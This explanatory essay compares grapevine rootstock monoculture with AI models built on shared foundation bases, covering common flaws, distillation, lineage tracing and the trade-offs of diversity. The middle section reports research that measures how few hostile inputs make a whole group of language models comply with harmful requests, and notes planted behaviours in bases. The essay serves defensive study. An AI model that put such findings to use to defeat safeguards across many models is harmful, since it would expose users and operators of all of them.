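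Spiro then looked for signs that AI errors had spread to human forecasters. Spiro compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with those from at least two months after, using 179 questions that were open in both periods. The forecasts had moved slightly towards the models' estimates, with a correlation of 0.20. But they were also moving towards the right answers as news came in, and the models' estimates often lay in the same direction. After allowing for this, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models.

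The study was too small to rule out an influence. It had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters who have little reason to copy a model. Their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. People with less experience might rely more on AI forecasts.

The influence may have run mainly from people to models. Before ChatGPT's launch, people overestimated the chance of events in much the same subjects as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. On technology questions, both were about 25 percentage points too high. The resemblance disappeared after the launch, whereas it would have grown stronger if people were picking up the models' biases. With only five subjects, this change could easily be due to chance. Spiro suggests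 that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, a model with a different base may well have the same ones, since its developer probably trained it on much of the same writing.

### One teacher for many models

Models with different bases can also acquire the same flaw after pretraining if their developers train them on the outputs of one teacher model. Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, works best when the two share a base. But in ordinary distillation, a student with any base can learn the mistakes that appear in the teacher's outputs.

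In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared 30 pairs of teacher and student models that classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In every pair, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes after distillation than it did when trained without a teacher. Distillation also removed more mistakes than it added, so students became both more accurate and more like their teachers.

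Language models trained on one teacher's outputs may also become vulnerable to the same hostile inputs. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, introduced a way to measure this for a whole group of models:

systemic adversarial robustness = smallest number of distinct inputs that together make a chosen share of the models fail / number of models in the group

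Suppose a group has five models, A to E. One input makes A, B and C fail, another makes C and D fail, and a third makes only E fail. The first input alone defeats 60 per cent of the group, so the group's robustness at that level is 1/5, or 0.2. Defeating 80 per cent takes two inputs (0.4), and defeating all five models takes three (0.6). If each input defeated only one model, the scores would be 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In both cases each model has an input that defeats it, so testing the models one at a time would not reveal the difference.

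Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested two groups of language models on 100 harmful requests. They compared the original models with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and with versions then trained further on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The table shows the mean number of distinct inputs needed to make every model in the group fail.

| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After Claude Opus's outputs as well |
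|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama model | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced the number by 25 per cent for the eight models but only 6 per cent for the six. Further training on Claude Opus's outputs reduced it by 6 per cent for the eight and 44 per cent for the six. Both groups trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs first, so it's unclear whether the later drop among the six models came from the new teacher or from the extra training. The search for inputs may have missed some that would defeat more models at once, so the numbers are upper limits.

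The reductions could also have occurred because fine-tuning weakened each model's safeguards, so that fewer inputs were needed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues examined this in a group of ten smaller models. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced the group's robustness, measured at 85 per cent of the models, by 15.0 per cent, but reduced the models' individual robustness by only 5.3 per cent.

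This suggests that the models' weaknesses became more alike, although one input could also defeat several more models if every model had become slightly weaker. Training each model in a comparison group on a different teacher would help separate the two explanations. If the weaknesses did become more alike, eight companies that chose different bases could lose some of the benefit of that choice by later training their models on the same teacher's outputs.

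### What changing the base removes

Switching to a different base removes flaws that exist only in the old base, such as a tokenizer fault or a planted behaviour. It may not remove a false belief common on the web or a mistake both models learned from the same teacher model. Similarly, replacing AXR1 with a phylloxera-resistant rootstock does not protect a vineyard from fanleaf virus.

The beta-factor model can include both kinds of shared cause. In an invented example, each of two models fails on 5 per cent of cases. A flaw in the base accounts for 1 percentage point, a flaw in widely used training data for 0.5, and causes specific to each model for the other 3.5.

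| Arrangement | Chance that both models fail |
|---|---|
| Same base and same training data | About 1.6% |
| Different bases, same training data | About 0.7% |
| No shared causes | 0.25% |

In this example, changing the base cuts the chance of a joint failure by more than half, but the chance is still nearly three times as high as for independent models. If the shared data caused 1 percentage point of the failures and the base caused 0.5, changing the base would reduce the chance of a joint failure only from about 1.6 to 1.2 per cent.

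## Ways to reduce the risk, and what they cost

Replacing a flawed rootstock takes far longer than replacing a flawed foundation model, but the precautions are similar. Grape growers and AI developers can create new bases, use several at once, check the originals that others copy, and watch for early signs of failure.

### Rootstocks from new parents

In 2024 the German Federal Plant Variety Office registered two new rootstocks, Libero and Vinto, after breeders at Geisenheim spent more than 30 years crossing and testing vines. According to *Evaluation of novel grapevine rootstocks for phylloxera tolerance and agronomic performance*, breeding a rootstock takes this long because breeders can't judge a vine's tolerance of stress until it is fully established in a vineyard.

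Both new rootstocks are offspring of Börner, a cross between *V. riparia* and *Vitis cinerea*. Most rootstocks depend on three other species, *V. riparia* among them, but not on *V. cinerea*. When phylloxera feeds on Börner, the cells around the wound die so quickly that the insect can't keep feeding or reproduce. An independent authority scored the new rootstocks and two established ones for galls, giving higher scores for heavier infestation.

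| Rootstock | Leaf galls | Root galls |
|---|---|---|
| Libero | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Vinto | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| SO4 | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Kober 5 BB | 5.8 | 3.5 |

The extra resistance may reduce yield. Riesling produced 7 per cent less on Libero and 8 per cent less on Vinto than on Börner. Schiava Grossa, a heavy-cropping variety, produced 16 and 22 per cent less on the same two rootstocks than on SO4. These figures are rough, because each trial site had only 20 vines on each rootstock and no repeated plots.

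Libero and Vinto inherited their root resistance from the same region of one Börner chromosome. A phylloxera strain that overcame this resistance could threaten all three rootstocks. Libero and Vinto might still have some protection from their other parents, but planting both spreads the risk less than planting two rootstocks with different sources of resistance.

Breeders are widening their search for rootstock parents. *Enhancing grapevine rootstock genetic diversity through novel American Vitis progenies* (Bianchi, Eccheli and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian collection of about 500 rootstock plants with only 232 distinct genetic profiles. The researchers chose 70 plants to represent the collection and added 30 raised from little-used American species, such as *Vitis arizonica* and *Vitis monticola*. This increased the genetic variety, but they are still testing how the new plants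 cope with stress.

Vasudevan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the genomic diversity of global grapevine rootstocks*, sequenced the genomes of 26 rootstocks. They assembled the two sets of chromosomes in each plant separately, which gave 52 sets to compare. Breeders could eventually use this work to check whether two rootstocks rely on the same resistance genes, and to choose seedlings by their DNA. Choosing by DNA would save time at the seedling stage, but a promising vine would still need years of testing in vineyards.

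### Independent bases for models

The equivalent remedy in AI is to train more base models from scratch. This is expensive, and its value depends on whether each new model is trained on its own data.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far several models that learn from one data set can avoid failing together on yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. If three models instead learn from independent data, and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting a certain case wrong, all three will get it wrong only 0.1 per cent of the time.

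Models trained on the same data may all lack the same information. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can't judge correctly without examples. In a data set of 1,000 people, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody belongs to that group, and every model trained on it may then make the same mistake. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent takes about 4,600 people, and reducing it to 0.01 per cent takes about 9,200. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, whatever the learning method, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the chance of joint failure on a case down to γ.

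Other mistakes come from random choices during training, so training again on the same data can help. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on joint failure for methods that give stable answers from one data sample to another:

chance that all k models fail ≤ (2q + √ρ)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that a single model gets the case wrong, and it must be below one half. The stability measure, ρ, is the chance that the method's answer changes when it receives a new data sample but makes the same random choices. If q is 5 per cent and ρ is 1 per cent, three models will fail together at most 0.8 per cent of the time, for at least 90 per cent of data samples. But a method this stable needs so much data that giving each model its own data is usually more efficient.

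A shared base adds another common cause of failure. Suppose each base has a 10 per cent chance of a blind spot for a certain case, and each model derived from it gets that case wrong 90 per cent of the time if the base has the blind spot and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. Three derivatives of one base then all fail about 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for three derivatives of independent bases. Cohen and colleagues conclude that repeating only the fine-tuning can't generally repair a blind spot in the base.

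The proofs concern simple decisions with correct labels, so they don't give failure rates for language models, but they do show why new bases need new data. A company that trains five bases on the same web pages pays for pretraining five times and may still leave the same groups out of all five.

### Clean stock and checked weights

Nurseries can test their mother vines for viruses and treat the young plants. An abstract in the IVES Conference Series reports that hot water combined with *Trichoderma*, a beneficial fungus, protects nursery vines against trunk diseases. *Evaluation of novel grapevine rootstocks* recommends keeping phylloxera out of mother-vine fields and removing its refuges in abandoned vineyards. These measures reduce infection and the number of insects, but even a clean cutting of AXR1 would still have weak resistance to phylloxera.

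A model's publisher can post a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file. Anyone who downloads the model can repeat the calculation, and if even one weight has changed, the codes will almost certainly differ. This takes little time and detects a damaged or substituted file, but not a flaw in the publisher's original.

Deliberately planted behaviour takes more work to find. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) points to a detection method that compares a derivative with its base and works less well without the base's weights. A buyer who doesn't know which base a model came from can't make full use of this method.

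### Early warnings

Researchers maintain PHYLLI, an international database of phylloxera strains. It identifies each strain by seven DNA markers and records how the insects behave on different vines. A shared record like this could help growers tell a local problem from a strain that is spreading.

Another abstract in the IVES Conference Series describes severe phylloxera infestation in a five-hectare vineyard in Apulia, southern Italy. The vines were on 1103 Paulsen, a purely American rootstock also widely used in France. They had declined over four years despite extra water and fertiliser. A single vineyard is weak evidence that the rootstock's resistance has failed, because something else may have weakened the vines first, but growers would want to know early if the same thing happened elsewhere.

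AI developers can look for common failures by giving several models the same tests and recording which cases they all fail. Systemic adversarial robustness applies the same idea to hostile inputs. Comparing results takes little work once each model has been tested, but searching for new hostile inputs takes much more. Developers also have to repeat the tests whenever a model changes, and they will still miss any flaw the tests don't cover.

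### Moving to a new base

A new vine spends a year in the nursery, bears little before its third year in the vineyard, and takes even longer to reach full production. A grower who replants loses several crops as well as paying for the plants, which helps explain why replacing AXR1 cost California over $1 billion.

A developer who has kept a model's training data and tests can fine-tune a new base on the same data and compare the results. Training a small adapter may take only hours, so most of the work is checking that the new model behaves well. Switching could take days or weeks in total, though a hospital or bank might need longer to approve the change.

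Moving to a new base model is much harder if the developer has kept only the adapter. *Heirloom* (2026), which looks at language models on phones, describes an adapter with 17.4 million weights, taking up 35 megabytes, for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. The new base has fewer layers, most of them with a different internal design, and it numbers the pieces of text in its vocabulary differently. The old adapter's matrices don't match the parts of the new model they would have to attach to.

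The usual answer is to train a new adapter, but *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025), a paper on image generators, observes that the original data is often unavailable. Researchers have developed several ways around this:

- *Cross-LoRA* (2025) uses matrix algebra to fit an old adapter to a different base without any data or further training.
- Trans-LoRA, a method that *GRAFT* (2026) describes, uses the old model to generate new training examples from a few originals.
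- *GRAFT* itself uses the old adapter as a starting point for further training, but still needs data for the new task.

If a developer leaves a flawed base model but trains the new model on examples the old one generated, the new model can repeat the old one's mistakes.

### Why a repair doesn't spread

When a developer corrects a base model, the derivatives that other people have already made do not change. Suppose the original base has weights W0 and a company's full fine-tuning changed them by D. If the base's developer later issues a correction, C, the two models are:

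corrected base = W0 + C

existing derivative = W0 + D

The derivative is a separate file and doesn't contain the correction. Its owner could try adding the correction, but would have to test the result because the correction and the fine-tuning might interfere with each other.

An adapter is easier to update in principle because the base is a separate file, so the owner can attach the old adapter to a corrected base of the same design. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested this by attaching adapters for Llama 3.1 8B to later versions of the model. How well they worked depended on the kind of update. An update can change the internal signals that an adapter relies on, so retraining each adapter is more reliable, but it delays the new version.

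A company that hosts a model can correct it for all its customers at once. This is the fastest kind of repair, but any new flaw in the update also reaches every customer. No company can correct every downloaded copy of a model this way. The rapid shift from Llama to Qwen among new derivatives, for example, did not repair the Llama derivatives already in use.

Breeders can't quickly repair planted vines either, because releasing a better rootstock doesn't change the roots already in the ground. But a grower can usually see that a vine is dying, while a model with a serious flaw may appear to work normally.

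### Finding the affected models

Anyone who discovers a flaw in a base model needs to find the models derived from it. Model cards are the obvious place to start, but naming the base model is optional and nobody verifies what is named. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that people can hide where a model came from or falsely claim that somebody else's model is derived from their own.

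A model's weights contain evidence of its ancestry, because fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two models after removing patterns that training tends to produce in any model of that design. In the main tests, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The method also identified derivatives after compression and did not classify distilled models as descendants. On public Llama 2 models, it correctly identified three related models and seven unrelated ones. It requires access to the weights, and the two models must have compatible designs.

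*Who Built This Model?* (2026) also uses weights and distinguishes models that share a base from models that only belong to the same series. This matters for a family like Qwen, which includes many separate bases.

It is harder to tell which of two models descends from the other than to tell that they are related. A flaw passes from parent to child, so an investigator needs to know which model came first. In November 2026, Ogawa and colleagues published a way to determine this without seeing the weights. They use only the probability that each model assigns to the correct answers in sets of examples. Fine-tuning on a task raises this probability for that task's examples, and later descendants tend to keep some of the increase.

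For each possible parent and child, their main method, TRACE-Edge, measures the change on every task and calculates:

score = largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, largest fall)

Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, then fine-tunes the result on translation. From the mathematics model to the final model, only translation improves, say by 0.5, so the score is 0.5. From the base to the final model, mathematics improves by 0.8 and translation by 0.5, so the score is 0.3. From the final model back to the mathematics model, translation falls by 0.5, so the score is −0.5. The mathematics model is therefore the best candidate for the final model's parent. TRACE-Edge then finds the family tree with the highest total score.

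Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small family trees from three base models to test this. They also tried TRACE-Set, which estimates the tasks in each model's history and looks for a parent with exactly one task fewer. The table shows how often each method found the right parent.

| Method | Using the actual training examples | Using other examples of the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the base is every model's parent | 32% | 32% |
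| Compare the models' outputs | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |

An outside investigator would rarely have the actual training examples, so the right-hand column is more realistic. The main tests also assumed that the investigator knew the original base and every possible task, that no model was missing from the tree, and that nobody had merged two models. Accuracy would probably be lower on a public library with millions of models.

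When Ogawa and colleagues compared the weights instead, they found every parent–child link in their trees, but not which model was the parent. Weights are therefore the better evidence when they are available. Developers could avoid much of this work by recording the exact version of the base, the training data and the tests when they make a derivative. Keeping the record takes very little effort then, and it can be impossible to reconstruct later.

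### The cost of using several bases

A grower can plant several rootstocks and match each one to the soil, but the vines may then need different pruning and watering. A company that uses several base models has to test and maintain each one. Rich, an analyst at the security firm Securosis, wrote in *Thoughts on Diversity and False Diversity* (2010) that using several software systems makes a complete failure less likely, but gives attackers more places to attack and adds more parts that can fail.

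A weaker alternative also raises the number of ordinary errors. Suppose a company's best model answers 100,000 requests a day and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, while the best model on another base gets 4 per cent wrong. If the company splits its requests equally between them, daily errors rise from 2,000 to 3,000, which adds about 1.1 million errors over three years. If each base fails completely on one day in that time, the company has two days when about half its requests fail instead of one day when they all do.

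That is worthwhile only if losing everything at once is exceptionally harmful. Keeping the second model in reserve avoids most of the extra errors, because the company uses it only when the first model fails. But the company still has to keep the reserve model tested and ready, and notice the failure in time. A reserve helps little against a subtle bias that nobody detects. For growers, a similar arrangement would be expensive, because a reserve vineyard needs land and care every year.

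### The case for diversity

Computer security specialists had this argument about Microsoft Windows. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues warned that most of the world's computers were vulnerable to the same attacks. Windows made up 94 per cent of consumer operating system sales in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because the machines they attacked were so similar.

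Spare computers, like a reactor's spare pumps, are little help if they have the same weakness as the ones they back up, so Geer and colleagues recommended using more than one kind of system. The trade association that published their report had warned against software monopolies during the antitrust case against Microsoft, so it wasn't neutral, but the technical point doesn't depend on its motives.

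Kleinberg and Raghavan found that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an attack or other shock. Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from a pool of one outstanding candidate and several ordinary ones. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate last 30 per cent of the time. A shared algorithm does this only 15 per cent of the time. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate in this invented example.

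| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 55.3% | 42.5% |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But both are worse off when both use it than when both use their own evaluators, because the outstanding candidate gets a job only 85 per cent of the time instead of 91 per cent. With separate evaluators, one firm may still notice her if the other overlooks her, but a mistake in a shared ranking makes both firms miss her.

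Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. This gives the firm that hires second a reason to prefer an independent ranking. The second is that this firm does better, on average, when the firm hiring before it uses a less accurate ranking.

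The proof considers an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. At that point, the total value of the people hired when both firms use the algorithm equals:

value of the first hire by an evaluator + value of the second hire by an evaluator after a rival used the algorithm

If both firms used their own evaluators, the first term would be the same, but the second would be higher because the rival would be less accurate, so the total would also be higher. If the algorithm is made slightly more accurate, both firms strictly prefer it, even though the total is still lower than with their own evaluators.

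The loss from sharing an algorithm may be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with two firms and three candidates, it was about 4 per cent. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire was 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. Sharing an algorithm made no difference under one standard model of ranking errors, and could help under another.

### The case for a common base

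Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when firms choose their rankings freely and settle on stable choices, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of what it would be under the best possible choices. This holds for any number of firms and rankings. (This Kleinberg is Robert, not Jon, who co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

To see why, consider the people the firms would hire if they made the best choices. If other firms have already hired people who account for at least half of that group's value, that value isn't lost. Otherwise, enough good candidates remain that firms would gain by switching to the best choices, unless they were already doing at least half as well.

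The guarantee assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. It weakens if rankings are systematically biased, and sets no limit if the bias can be arbitrarily large. A shared base that consistently undervalues a certain group would have this kind of bias, so the guarantee offers the least reassurance about the most serious shared flaws.

Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that a shared algorithm does not necessarily leave more people without work, because the number of jobs stays the same. If every firm ranks you second, you may still get a job, because the top-ranked applicant can take only one. In earlier simulations, a shared model left far more applicants without an interview, but those simulations counted interviews rather than jobs.

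Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining several algorithms into one shared ranking. When they simulated the hiring of 1,000 candidates, the combined ranking chose the best people, separate algorithms came a close second, and a single ordinary algorithm came third. But collecting all the separate judgements may cost too much in practice, and combining models helps less if they make the same mistakes.

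A stronger argument for diversity concerns what people learn over time. If everyone relies on one system and a good option gets a few unlucky results, everyone may abandon that option. Separate systems are less likely to make the same early mistake. In one model, separate systems identified the better of two options more often than a shared one, given enough time.

A common base also lets people concentrate their testing. Suppose it takes an average of 1,000 hours to find a certain kind of flaw, and testers have the same chance of finding it in every hour. If they spend 5,000 hours on one base, they have a 0.7 per cent chance of missing the flaw. If they divide the same time equally among five bases with one such flaw each, the chance is 37 per cent for each base, so on average nearly two of the five would keep their flaw.

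Critics of *CyberInsecurity* (2003) doubted that diversity would stop attackers. The analyst Michael Gartenberg argued in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that any popular operating system would attract them. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *CyberInsecurity*, still considered monoculture dangerous, but concluded in *Software Monoculture* (2010) that protecting existing systems mattered even more.

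Microsoft tried to get some of the benefits of diversity while keeping a common system. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that the company planned to scramble code in Windows Vista to make it harder for viruses and worms to attack.

The hiring arguments also depend on a fixed number of jobs. Firms with 90 jobs to fill will still hire 90 people, however flawed their shared ranking is. Many other uses of AI have no similar limit on the total harm, so one hostile input could disable every model derived from the same base.
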